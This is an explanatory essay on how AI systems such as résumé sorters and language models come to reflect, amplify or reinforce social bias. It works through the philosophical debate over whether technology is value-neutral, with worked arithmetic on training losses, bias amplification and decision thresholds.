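# How AI systems reflect and reinforce social bias, and how to teach it

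## How AI systems learn from people, and what social bias means

Social bias in artificial intelligence (AI) is a systematic and unfair difference in how an AI system treats or portrays social groups, such as women and men, ethnic groups, or speakers of different dialects. The subject became widely known in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica reported on COMPAS, software that American judges and parole officers used to estimate the risk of reoffending. They found that it overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones, though its maker disputed this. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (Simon, Wong and Rieder, 2020) recounts the studies of hiring systems, credit scoring and face recognition that followed.

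Most current AI systems learn from examples that come from people, such as what they wrote, whom they hired, and which of two answers they preferred. People who hold the neutral-tool view say that a technology has no values of its own and only its users can be biased. Critics reply that every design rests on somebody's values. To judge between these views, it helps to know where people make decisions when developing a system.

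### A résumé sorter, step by step

A hypothetical firm receives more job applications than its staff can read and wants software to sort them, as several real companies have. Over ten years, its recruiters read 20,000 résumés and invited 2,000 of the applicants to an interview. Each invitation was a recruiter's judgment, and the reasons mostly went unrecorded. A personnel manager decides which of these records to use as training data, the examples from which the system learns. The manager could use all ten years or only the last three, and every branch or only head office. A developer chooses the features, which are the facts about each applicant to include, such as years of experience, degree, previous job titles and postcode.

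The manager also has to choose a target, the quantity that the system will predict. The firm wants good employees, but its records have no column for that, only for "invited to interview", "hired" and "still here after two years". Each of these targets would produce a different sorter. *Bias in Machine Learning* (Hellström, Dignum and Bensch, 2020) gives a similar example from bank loans, where designers sometimes have to create the concept of "creditworthiness" before a system can predict it, and creating it can add another bias.

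Suppose the manager picks "invited to interview". Each past applicant *i* becomes a pair: a list of features, *xᵢ*, and an outcome, *yᵢ*, which is 1 for an invitation and 0 for a rejection. Training is then a search for a function *f* that turns features into outcomes with as little error as possible. In its most common form, the error is

L(f) = Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

which adds up, over all past applicants, the squared gap between the prediction and what the recruiters did. The developer chooses which family of functions to search and how to count errors. An optimisation program then adjusts the function's weights, the numbers that fix how much each feature counts, until the total stops falling. Nobody sets the weight on a particular postcode by hand. But an "error" here means any departure from the recruiters' decisions. If they passed over able applicants from one district, a function that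 favours those applicants gets a worse total than a function that passes them over too.

The fitted model gives each new applicant a score, say 0.62, which is roughly the chance that the firm's past recruiters would have invited someone with those features. The score has no effect until the head of personnel sets a cut-off, perhaps at 0.7 because the staff can manage only fifty interviews a month. Hellström and colleagues point out that a cut-off can work against groups with few examples in the data. Less data normally means more uncertainty, so a system may class an application as "approve" but still turn it down because the probability is below the cut-off. Finally, the firm's management decides how to use the scores. Recruiters may read every résumé with the score beside it, or the software may send out rejections that no one has reviewed.

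### How a language model learns

Developers fit a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in much the same way but on a far larger scale. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, they collect a huge amount of text from web pages, books and other sources. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every token, which is a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the word the model is trained to predict.

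The penalty for each prediction is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If writers continue "the nurse said that" with "she" nine times for every "he", the best prediction is 0.9 for "she" and 0.1 for "he". The developers decide which text to collect and what to filter out, but the text itself comes from millions of writers, most of whom didn't know that a model would learn from it.

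A model fresh from pre-training continues text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Developers change that in post-training, using examples, ratings and written rules. They train the model on sample conversations that contain the kind of answer they want. They also ask raters to compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. They use these choices to train a reward model, a separate model that scores answers as the raters would, and then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Many developers also write down principles and have an AI model grade answers against them. The people who shape the model's behaviour at this stage therefore include those who write the sample conversations, the raters, and the staff who write the raters' guidelines and the principles.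 After release, companies that build products on the model add their own instructions, and each user writes a prompt.

### Three meanings of "bias"

Discussions of bias in AI systems often go wrong because people use the word differently. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, observe that some people use "bias" as a neutral description and others as a criticism, which causes confusion. They use the word in its older, neutral sense, to mean deviation from a standard, so it matters which standard is used.

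In statistics, bias is error that is consistently in one direction. For example, a river gauge with a calibration fault might make every reading five centimetres too high. Taking more readings would not help, because their average would still be five centimetres too high. The gauge has only this statistical kind of bias, because it does not generalise beyond what it measures and does not affect any social group.

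Inductive bias is any assumption that lets a learner go beyond its data. A learner needs one because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples perfectly, and most of them only memorise the examples. In 1980, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell named this preference for some functions over others "bias". For example, a program that predicts how far a spring stretches under a given weight might consider only straight lines. This assumption is correct within the range where springs stretch in proportion to the load, so the predictions there are not systematically too high or too low, and again no social group is involved. An appendix to *How to Shift Bias* relates inductive bias to statistical bias in a simple model. When the learner's assumption is as strong as it can be, the statistical bias is zero if the assumption is correct and as large as possible if it is wrong.

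Social bias can occur without the other two kinds, even in a procedure that involves no machine learning. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2025) describes how school boards in the Toronto area placed pupils in online classes in alphabetical order in 2020. Hiring enough teachers took longer than planned, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had to wait. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late. Alphabetical order doesn't estimate anything, so it can't be statistically biased, and it doesn't generalise from examples, but here it caused one ethnic group to lose two weeks of teaching. Stinson also recalls supervising a university exam in the room at the end of the alphabet, where all but one of about eighty students with Z surnames were Asian. The sorting was just as uneven, but it didn't disadvantage anyone because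 the room had the same desks and lighting as the others.

Suppose the résumé sorter predicts the recruiters' decisions perfectly. Measured against those decisions, it has no statistical bias, but if the recruiters were prejudiced, it is as socially biased as they were. A developer who calls the model unbiased and a rejected applicant who calls it biased could both be right, because they could be using the word in different senses.

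### Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition

*Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, is the standard starting point for social bias in computing. They call a computer system biased if it "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. They consider discrimination unfair when the system denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns them an undesirable outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. Both conditions must hold, so an isolated glitch does not count as bias, and neither does a systematic difference that is fair. For example, hospital records show more prostate cancer among men than among women, which Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, cite as a difference that needs no correction.

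Friedman and Nissenbaum sort biases by origin. Preexisting bias comes from people or institutions and usually exists before the system does. In one of their examples, a client writes personal racial prejudice into the specifications for loan approval software. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology or from the way designers turn a human matter into something computable. They imagine a program meant to pick the recipients of a scarce drug at random, whose flawed random-number generator favours people near the end of the database. Emergent bias appears only in use, when knowledge or values have changed since the design, or when the actual users differ from the expected ones. For example, a machine with written instructions will shut out people who cannot read.

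The scheme is still widely used, though Stinson argues that it is too coarse for present-day systems. Her example is Street Bump, a phone app that detected potholes during car journeys and reported them to the city for repair. Wealthy districts sent in more reports because smartphones were more common there. This bias could equally count as preexisting, because the inequality was there first; as technical, because the app needed a particular kind of phone; or as emergent, because the users were not the ones the designers had expected. Stinson proposes asking separately at which stage of the system the bias sits and who, if anyone, is to blame for it. Blame is hard to assign in the case of the Toronto school boards, because it is unclear whether they should have foreseen the delay.

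### Two kinds of harm

A biased system can cause allocative or representational harm, a distinction that goes back to work by Solon Barocas and colleagues in 2017. Allocative harm means unfairly distributing goods or opportunities, such as jobs, loans and housing. Representational harm means demeaning, stereotyping or omitting a group. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) illustrates the second kind with search engines that returned more pictures of men than of women for "doctor", and pornographic sites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls". Such results harm a group by affecting what users believe about it, and so its standing in society, even though nobody directly loses a job because of them.

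The résumé sorter causes allocative harm if it unfairly screens out one group. A general-purpose language model can cause both kinds of harm, since one person may ask it to rank applicants and another to write a story about a doctor. Investigators can measure allocative harm in hiring by counting who received an interview, but harm to a group's standing builds up over many pictures and sentences and is much harder to trace to any single output.

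### Reflecting, amplifying and reinforcing

A system reflects a social bias when it reproduces a bias already in its source. It amplifies the bias when its outputs are more biased than the source. It reinforces the bias when its use strengthens the bias in society. Writers often treat these as the same thing, although each needs its own evidence.

To tell reflecting from amplifying, investigators compare a gap in the outputs with the same gap in the training data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, use a simple measure:

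BiasAmp = Δ(model) − Δ(data)

where each Δ is the difference between two groups in the rate of some favourable result. Say the firm's recruiters invited 12% of men and 8% of women, a gap of four percentage points. A sorter that selects 12% and 8% has a BiasAmp of zero and reflects the gap. One that selects 14% and 6% doubles it, for a BiasAmp of four points. A negative value means that the system has narrowed or even reversed the gap.

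Wang and colleagues applied the measure to a model that marks short answers from a Californian science test for eighth-graders. Human markers gave the top score less often to pupils still learning English than to other pupils. The model widened that gap on all five questions studied, by between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4 to 9.0% of the original gap. They think this happened because training minimises the average error, and high-scoring answers from English learners made up less than 1% of all answers, too few to influence the result much. They had cut the training data to 1% of what was available, to imitate the small data sets that most test questions have, so the finding applies to models trained on little data.

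A better-known case comes from *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied software that labels the activity in a photograph and the person doing it. The cook was a woman in about 67% of the cooking pictures in the training data, but the trained model labelled the cook as a woman in 84% of the pictures it labelled as cooking. Across all activities, the share of the more common gender rose by an average of five percentage points, though it rose in only about 46% of them. Software can amplify a bias in this way by always picking the likelier option. If "she" follows "the nurse said that" 90% of the time in the training text, a language model that gives "she" a probability of 0.9 matches that text, but software that always prints the most probable word will print "she" every time.

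A model with a BiasAmp of zero can still be unfair. As *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) explains, the idea of amplification assumes no prior view of what would be fair, so a model that exactly copies a grossly unjust gap does not amplify it. Amplification is also hard to measure in language models. In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that these models amplify human distortions rather than just reflect them, but acknowledge that nearly all the research they cite comes from outsiders without access to the training data. Without that access, researchers often have to compare a model with human volunteers instead of with the text it learned from. This is a weaker test, because a model that shows more prejudice than today's volunteers might still be reflecting older or cruder writing.

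To show that an AI system reinforces bias, researchers need evidence from people and institutions, ideally a comparison over time between places that use the system and similar places that do not. Hellström and colleagues describe how reinforcement could happen in policing. Police record many arrests in areas with many officers, a crime-prediction system trained on those records sends more officers there, and those officers record more arrests. Marin-Llobet and colleagues suggest a similar loop for language models and cite hiring experiments in which participants largely adopted a system's moderate racial bias. Such experiments can show that a system influences individual decisions. To show that the bias grows in society, researchers would also have to track how those decisions affect later hiring and training data.

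A system can reinforce a bias without amplifying it. Suppose five hundred employers with different hiring habits all bought the same résumé sorter, which exactly copied the old preferences of one of them. The other 499 could then also reject an applicant whom that firm would have rejected.

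## Is AI neutral? The argument against, premise by premise

On the neutral-tool view, a knife is neither good nor bad, whether it is used to kill an innocent person or to peel an orange for a starving one, and only its user deserves praise or blame. Boaz Miller uses this example in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* and notes that most philosophers of technology reject the view, though it remains common among developers and the general public. In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson cites a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 40% of respondents believed that computer programs can make decisions free of human bias, while 58% believed that programs will always reflect it. The survey came four years before ChatGPT, so opinion may have changed since.

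The view that AI is neutral is attractive partly because the same tool often does serve opposite purposes, and because a manager who blames "the algorithm" for a bad decision may be avoiding responsibility. A further argument, specific to AI, is that an algorithm is just mathematics, which has no prejudices, so any bias comes from the data. In 2020 a program that sharpens blurred photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into an image of a white man with blue eyes. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". The program had learned from photographs of mainly white people, and he said that training it on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.

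Whether an algorithm can discriminate depends largely on what "algorithm" means. Stinson points out that nobody can sensibly accuse "2 + 2 = 4" of discrimination, while an entire automated hiring system obviously can discriminate. The disputed cases are in between, where "algorithm" means a set of rules for a particular task.

### Winner's bridges

In 1980 the political theorist Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* that technology can be political in itself, either because someone designed it to settle a political question or because it requires a certain political order, as he thought nuclear power did. His main example of deliberate design is about two hundred low overpasses on Long Island, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. Robert Moses, who built roads and parks in New York from the 1920s to the 1970s, supposedly made them too low for buses. Poor and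 black New Yorkers, who depended on buses, would then have had trouble reaching the beaches.

Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced this story to Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses and found that it rested on two interviews. According to Caro, Moses had told one interviewee, an engineer who worked for him, to build the bridges too low for buses. The other, a regional planner, had measured a bridge with a yardstick, found eleven feet at the kerb, and inferred the motive. Joerges objects that American parkways barred buses and trucks anyway, so Moses could hardly have admitted them even if he had wanted to. He adds that ordinary roads also led to the beaches and that raising the bridges would have been expensive. He does not clear Moses of racism, but he doubts that Moses used the bridges to discriminate.

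If he is right, the best-known example of prejudice built into a physical structure is a poor one. The parkways still would not be neutral, because a road closed to buses serves people who own cars, whether a bridge or a regulation keeps the buses out and whatever the builder intended. Miller gives the less contested example of city benches with high bars between the seats, which stop homeless people from sleeping on them without most passers-by noticing.

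### Pitt's defence

Philosophers rarely defend the neutrality of technology outright. Heyndels names Joseph Pitt as the clear exception, for an essay of 2014 that was partly a response to Winner. Miller reconstructs Pitt's argument roughly as follows:

1. If artifacts contained values in more than a trivial sense, people could identify those values by examining the artifacts.
2. People cannot identify values by examining artifacts.
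3. So artifacts contain no values, or contain them only in a trivial sense.

Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a preferred state of affairs, which motivates action. Only people can endorse things, so on this definition objects can't have values. The blueprint of an overpass, for example, gives one number for the height and another for the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt sees no principled way to call one of them racism and the other engineering. He also asks whose values an object would contain. A university president may see a football stadium as a mark of prestige, while the players see it as a step towards a professional career.

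The blueprint challenge seems even harder to meet for AI, because an engineer could read every weight in a trained model without finding one that could be identified as the prejudice.

Miller rejects both premises. Values can be present without being easy to see, and the benches work so well partly because few people notice them. Investigators can also often identify values from sources such as design documents. Those for one computer game that teaches girls to program list autonomy and gender equity as guiding values. Under Miller's proposed test, an artifact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and nothing else would reasonably justify those features. He also thinks Pitt's definition comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it is unclear how an endorsement could be in an object. He prefers to define a value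 as anything that serves as a basis for ranking some states of affairs above others.

By that broader definition, it is easier to argue that AI isn't neutral than that a bridge isn't, because training requires somebody to write a ranking down. Under the résumé sorter's error measure, for example, copying the recruiters scores better than correcting them. Pitt could answer that this ranking belongs to the manager who chose the target, and that the software only applies it. The two sides would then agree on who chose what and with what effect, and would disagree mainly about whether to call the ranking a "value" of the software or only of the manager. Either way, someone who wants to judge the sorter has to examine the target.

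Miller's test would still miss most of the bias that people worry about in AI. Suppose the sorter uses postcodes, and this works against applicants from one district. The developer can say that postcodes help predict who will tire of a long commute. That is another reasonable justification, so the test does not apply, even though the applicants still lose out. An argument against neutrality that covers such systems can't depend on what their designers intended.

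### The empirical argument

One such case rests on observation:

1. AI systems learn from data that people produced, and people decide how to build them.
2. Much of this data, and many of these decisions, favour some social groups over others without good reason.
3. Training and use carry those preferences into the outputs, unless someone corrects them.
4. So many AI systems carry social bias.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. LeCun grants the part of the second premise that concerns data, but he leaves out design. Stinson's counterexample on design is k-means, one of the most basic methods for sorting data into groups. The method places a chosen number of centres, *k*, to minimise the total distance from the data points to their nearest centres.

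Suppose a region uses the method to place two clinics along a road. A hundred people live at kilometre 0, a hundred at kilometre 10, and four in a village at kilometre 30. With clinics at 0 and 10, only the villagers have to travel, 20 kilometres each and 80 in total. With one clinic in the village and the other anywhere between the two towns, the townspeople travel 1,000 kilometres in total. The method therefore places both clinics in the towns. (The usual version squares the distances, which leads to the same grouping here.) The data are complete and correct, but the villagers do badly because the designer chose to minimise total distance. Stinson reports that Ghadiri and colleagues changed the objective in 2021 so that, in a case like this, the smaller group gets its own centre.

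LeCun's remedy of better data would not help the village. It also would not have helped the Toronto pupils whose surnames began with Z, because the data that put them at a disadvantage was their real surnames.

The "unless" in the third premise matters because developers can sometimes find a bias and reduce it. The argument therefore supports a conclusion about many systems, but someone has to check whether any particular one is biased. Defenders of neutrality can also still argue that bias is a defect that careful engineers with good data could eventually remove.

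### The in-principle argument

Johnson argues against this fallback. She separates three questions people may mean when they ask whether algorithms are value-free. The first is whether human values influence the system at all, including through the data. She thinks they obviously do, because the data record social patterns, some of which are unjust. The second is whether engineers, leaving the data aside, in fact make their design decisions without regard to values. Often they don't, if only because employers want profits, but a defender of neutrality can attribute that to human weakness. The third is whether even a superhuman engineer, immune to money and self-interest, could build a value-free algorithm. Johnson answers no, at least for algorithms that work on real data and affect people.

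Her case can be arranged in six steps. "Epistemic" grounds, in the third, are those that concern only truth and accuracy.

1. A learning system draws conclusions that go beyond its data.
2. Many different conclusions fit the same data, so designers must add assumptions that favour some over others.
3. Designers cannot choose these assumptions on epistemic grounds alone.
4. When a system acts on an uncertain conclusion, someone must decide how much certainty is enough, which depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.
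5. How bad a mistake would be is a question of values.
6. So no usable learning system is free of values.

Two independent arguments support the conclusion, one based on the choice of assumptions and the other on the consequences of mistakes, so a critic has to refute both.

### What the data leave open

The first two premises restate why every learner needs an inductive bias, and three measurements are enough to illustrate the point. Suppose that inputs of 1, 2 and 3 gave outputs of 1, 2 and 3. The function f(x) = x fits them perfectly. So does

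g(x) = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

because the added product is zero at each of the three inputs. For an input of 4, f predicts 4 and g predicts 10. The measurements give no reason to prefer either. Philosophers call this underdetermination. Most people would choose f because it is simpler, but that preference did not come from the measurements.

Johnson argues against an ideal that the philosopher Louise Antony named "Dragnet objectivity", after the 1950s television series whose detective wanted just the facts. Someone who considered only the facts could never predict anything. Any prediction must at least assume that the future will resemble the past, and David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that the facts alone cannot justify this assumption, because its past successes support it only if one already accepts it.

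Few philosophers of science dispute any of this, and defenders of value-free science have adjusted their ideal to it. They accept that scientists need assumptions but want epistemic values alone to guide the choice. The usual starting point is Thomas Kuhn's 1977 list of such values: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. An engineer who chose assumptions using only these values would, by the adjusted ideal, be building a value-free system.

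The third premise is that no one can keep to it. Johnson takes the argument from Helen Longino, who drew a rival to Kuhn's list from feminist work in science. Kuhn wants new theories to be consistent with accepted ones. Longino's list includes novelty instead, because where accepted theories have helped to keep women invisible, consistency with them prolongs the problem. Johnson argues that the choice between consistency and novelty in a given case will rest partly on social and political aims. She also reads Longino as making a deeper point, that a seemingly epistemic value can reflect the social arrangements around it. Her example is the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992 with the same recommended dose for men and women. It was simpler to treat the male metabolism as standard. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly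 twice what they should take, and that many women still had enough of the drug in their blood the next morning to impair their driving.

The Ambien case looks like a failure to live up to epistemic values rather than proof that those values are secretly social. The assumption that men and women clear the drug at the same rate was false, and a researcher who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to test it. Johnson can partly answer this by pointing to whose body counted as the standard case, which helps explain why the error lasted so long. But that doesn't show that researchers could not have avoided the error, which Johnson would need to show to support a claim about what is possible in principle.

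### Sterkenburg's reply

Tom Sterkenburg develops this kind of objection in detail in *Values in Machine Learning*, a December 2025 preprint. He agrees that designers must add assumptions, but denies that social values must therefore determine which ones, because designers often have epistemic reasons for their choices.

His main example is a program from 1989 that read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained it on images of 16 by 16 pixels, taken from mail that passed through the Buffalo, New York, post office. They built in some knowledge about shapes. A detector that finds an edge in one corner of an image will be useful in the other corners too, and a 7 is still a 7 when it moves slightly to the left. These assumptions go beyond the data, but the researchers adopted them because they are true of handwriting.

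The preference for simple models can have a similar basis. In statistical learning theory it is a condition for a provable guarantee. Take a program that picks, from *N* candidate rules, the one with the fewest errors on *n* examples. A textbook result for this case says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of the chosen rule on new cases exceeds that of the best candidate by no more than

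2 √( ln(2N/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 candidates, the limit is 4.6 percentage points. With 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, it rises to 21.6 points. A designer who cares only about accuracy therefore has a reason to keep the list of candidates short.

Sterkenburg acknowledges several limits to the guarantee. It assumes that the examples and the new cases come independently from the same source, which is often doubtful for data about people. Modern neural networks also predict well with far more adjustable weights than the classical theory recommends, and nobody fully understands why. For social bias, a more important limit is that the chosen rule is only guaranteed to be close to the best of the candidates. If every candidate gives men and women the same dose, the best of them may still be dangerous for many women.

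Sterkenburg also answers two related arguments. Ravit Dotan starts from the "no free lunch" theorems, which prove that no learning method succeeds on every possible problem. Dotan concludes that accuracy cannot guide the choice of assumptions and that social values are natural candidates to do so. Sterkenburg replies that designers face one particular problem and can build in what they know about it. Others appeal to Hume and argue that assumptions about the future have no ultimate justification. Sterkenburg replies that, if so, social values can't provide one either, because that would solve Hume's problem.

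Sterkenburg does not conclude that machine learning is value-free. LeCun's group measured error by squared differences, partly because the training method needs a smooth function, and made other choices to suit what computers could handle. Knowledge of handwriting did not dictate these choices. The decision to read postcodes by machine, which could replace the people who had been reading them, was plainly practical and social. Sterkenburg adds that choices at different stages of a project probably affect one another, so social considerations may also influence the learning algorithm.

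This weakens the third premise considerably. Designers cannot choose every assumption on epistemic grounds, but many of their other reasons are matters of convenience, and Sterkenburg leaves open whether these should be called values, as ethical and social ones are. Choices made for convenience can still have social effects. Ratti and Russo argue in *Science and Values* that a method can promote values quite different from the ones that led someone to choose it. For example, the planner who gave both clinics to the towns may only have wanted a standard method that runs quickly.

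### The cost of being wrong

Sterkenburg sets aside the argument from mistakes, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest. It goes back to Richard Rudner, who pointed out in 1953 that no evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough, and how strong it should be depends on what happens if the hypothesis is wrong. In Johnson's version of Rudner's example, a manufacturer should demand more confidence in its seat-belt buckles than in its trouser-belt buckles. This possibility of error is called inductive risk.

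A little arithmetic shows where the values come in. Suppose a system estimates a probability *p* that there is a person in front of a camera, and must then act or do nothing. If it acts and nobody is there, it has raised a false alarm. If it does nothing and somebody is there, it has missed them. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm) and doing nothing costs p × C(miss). Acting is the cheaper option when

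p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 0.5. If a miss is four times as bad, the threshold is 0.2. At a probability of 0.3, the system should therefore do nothing in the first case and act in the second, although the evidence is the same.

Johnson compares two uses of software that recognises human shapes. In an office, it switches on the lights, and 75% accuracy would be annoying but acceptable. In a self-driving car, it has to prevent collisions, so its accuracy must be near perfect. If hitting a pedestrian is 999 times as bad as braking for no reason, the car should brake once the probability of hitting one reaches one in a thousand. More data could improve the estimate of that probability and show how often needless braking injures passengers, but data can't determine how many such injuries, or how many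 hours of delay, are as bad as one death.

A threshold implies a view about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody has thought about it. The résumé sorter's cut-off of 0.7, for instance, depended only on how many interviews the staff could manage. By the formula, 0.7 is the right threshold if a wasted interview is 7/3 times as bad as overlooking a suitable applicant. That might be a fair estimate of the harm to the firm, but an applicant who has been out of work for a year would weigh the two errors differently.

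The same problem arises in research. Heather Douglas, whose work Ratti and Russo summarise, considers a scientist who must decide whether the evidence shows that an air pollutant is toxic. A false positive would cause needless alarm and expensive regulation, and a false negative would leave people exposed to it. Douglas argues that scientists also make such judgments earlier, when they choose methods and classify data.

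Critics have two main replies. Isaac Levi accepted that scientists rely on values but wanted to admit only epistemic ones. This is hard to apply to a self-driving car, because epistemic values such as simplicity and breadth of scope don't help determine when it should brake. Richard Jeffrey's 1956 reply is more promising. He argued that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide what to do about them. An AI developer could say the same. The COMPAS handbook, for example, places the risk score in the first of five steps and leaves the interpretation and the plan to the staff.

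Johnson has several answers. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of 0.62 means accepting the hypothesis that 0.62 is the right figure, which could also be wrong. Defenders of Jeffrey deny that reporting a degree of confidence means accepting anything. Johnson doesn't settle that dispute, and she allows that a computer might come closer than a scientist to purely calculating probabilities. Her more practical points are that risk scores influence judges, according to several studies, and that most systems go on to turn probabilities into decisions.

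That last point seems enough to establish the fourth premise for nearly all AI in use. A chatbot has to answer a question or decline it. If it declines a harmless question about medicines, it fails a worried parent, and if it answers a malicious one, it may help a poisoner. Its developers have to decide how many harmless questions it can refuse to prevent one harmful answer. Jeffrey's reply holds for a system that only reports a probability and leaves people to decide what to do. Such systems exist, but the outcome still depends on a value judgment, which those people make.

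### From "value-laden" to "unfair"

Even if the in-principle argument succeeds, it does not show that AI systems are unfair, because a choice can depend on values and still be a good one. The car that brakes at one in a thousand is value-laden because its threshold rests on a judgment about the worth of a life, but it may still treat every pedestrian alike.

To show that the system is unfair, a critic also needs one premise about how the choice affects particular groups and another about why that effect is wrong. Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag possible fraud and stops payment on flagged claims. It rates the harm of missing a fraud at 4, and the harm of stopping an honest claim at 1 if the claimant has savings and 4 if the claimant will miss the rent. The formula then gives a threshold of 1/5, or 0.2, for people with savings and 4/8, or 0.5, for people without. The office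 could use 0.2 for everyone, which treats all claimants by the same rule but causes more hardship than it prevents among the poor. Or it could use both thresholds, which takes the hardship into account but stops payments to better-off claimants on weaker evidence. Both policies depend on value judgments, and each can be defended as the fair one. The formula doesn't determine which to choose, and it doesn't settle the similar dispute over recidivism scores either.

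Unfairness can also occur where nobody made a judgment about groups, as with the alphabetical classes in Toronto. To show that the pupils were treated unfairly, it is enough to know who waited and whether there was a good reason for it, without appealing to underdetermination or inductive risk.

The empirical argument can therefore show that a particular system is biased, given evidence about it, while the in-principle argument means that a developer can no longer defend a threshold or a target by saying that the mathematics required it.

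### The bias paradox

Many critics who complain that AI systems are biased also say that no system could be neutral. But if no system could be neutral, what is wrong with a biased one? Antony called this problem the bias paradox in *Quine as Feminist*, an essay about feminist philosophers who accused science of male bias while rejecting the idea of an impartial observer.

Her solution was to give up the assumption that bias is always bad. People need some initial leanings to learn anything, so the useful question is which leanings lead towards the truth and which lead away from it, and researchers can investigate that. The straight-line assumption about springs is a good bias, but later research showed that assuming women clear a drug as fast as men do was a bad one.

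This works well when the complaint is that a system makes errors, but it helps less when the system accurately predicts what happens in an unjust world. A sorter that perfectly predicts the decisions of prejudiced recruiters is biased in a way that makes its predictions true. In the dilemma Johnson describes, a program that relies on existing social patterns will inherit their injustice, while one that ignores them will predict present-day society badly. Choosing between these options is a value judgment.

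A second answer is therefore to look at how a system treats people. A critic can apply Friedman and Nissenbaum's standard of unreasonable grounds without assuming that a system can be free of values, just as people can object to a bribed judge without assuming that honest judges have no values. The standard must itself be defended, and reasonable people will disagree about some cases. But they can give reasons for their views, which would be pointless if every bias were as good as any other.

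Longino's answer was that a community becomes more objective as it exposes its assumptions to criticism from people with different backgrounds, since an assumption that everyone shares is hard to notice. Johnson similarly proposes ethical review boards for AI, modelled on those that approve medical research. Such criticism can reveal unnoticed assumptions, but the critics may still disagree about what to do next.

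Johnson also argues that if value-free algorithms are impossible, developers have no duty to build them, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Bringing values into the software is then no objection to a fairness rule, because values were there already. (Even-handedness between political parties is a separate aim.) For the same reason, a rejected applicant who objects to the résumé sorter doesn't have to show that a neutral one was available. The applicant need only point to a different target or cut-off that would have treated applicants from the overlooked district better, and ask what good reason the firm had for not using it.

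## How training data carries social bias

Yann LeCun proposed fixing the program that turned Barack Obama white by training it on different photographs. Whether better data can correct a bias depends on what is wrong with the data. The data may leave out some groups, accurately record discriminatory decisions, or misrepresent the world, for example if most photographs of a profession show young people while most of its members are middle-aged. Adding data about a missing group can help, but adding more records of prejudiced decisions only teaches a system to reproduce the prejudice more accurately.

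### Groups missing from the data

When a group supplies few of the examples, a system mostly learns the patterns of everyone else. Suppose a firm trains its résumé sorter to predict who will do well in the job. Its records include 1,000 people with a two-year gap in their employment. For 950 of them the gap meant unemployment, and 20% of these did well. The other 50 came from a country with compulsory military service, and 80% of them did well. (The figures are invented.) If the sorter knows only about the gap, the score with the smallest squared error is the average over all 1,000 people:

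(950 × 0.2 + 50 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.23

Former conscripts then score 0.23, although four in five of them would do well. Ten times as many records in the same proportions would give the same score. To score them more accurately, the firm needs a feature that separates military service from unemployment, and enough records of former conscripts to learn from.

Language models often learn from text that some groups had little part in writing. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) point out that Reddit users and Wikipedia editors are disproportionately male, and that developers often train models on text from both sites. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned mainly from Reddit data and from web pages that Reddit users linked to. The surveys that found more men on these sites date from 2011 and 2013, so the proportions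 may have changed. Guilbeault and colleagues suggest that a better balance of contributors might reduce bias, but they did not test this, and women can also repeat stereotypes about women.

### Accurate records of unfair decisions

The usual example of a system that learned from past discrimination is a recruiting tool that Amazon began to build in 2014 and later abandoned. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, is based on interviews with five anonymous people who knew the project. A team in Edinburgh, which grew to about a dozen people, built 500 models for particular jobs and locations. Each model learned to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, and the tool gave applicants one to five stars.

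Amazon's hiring tool was trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool treated women and men differently for software and other technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon changed the programs to ignore these terms, but the models could still discriminate in other ways. They already favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

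Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, both because the tool was biased and because it recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

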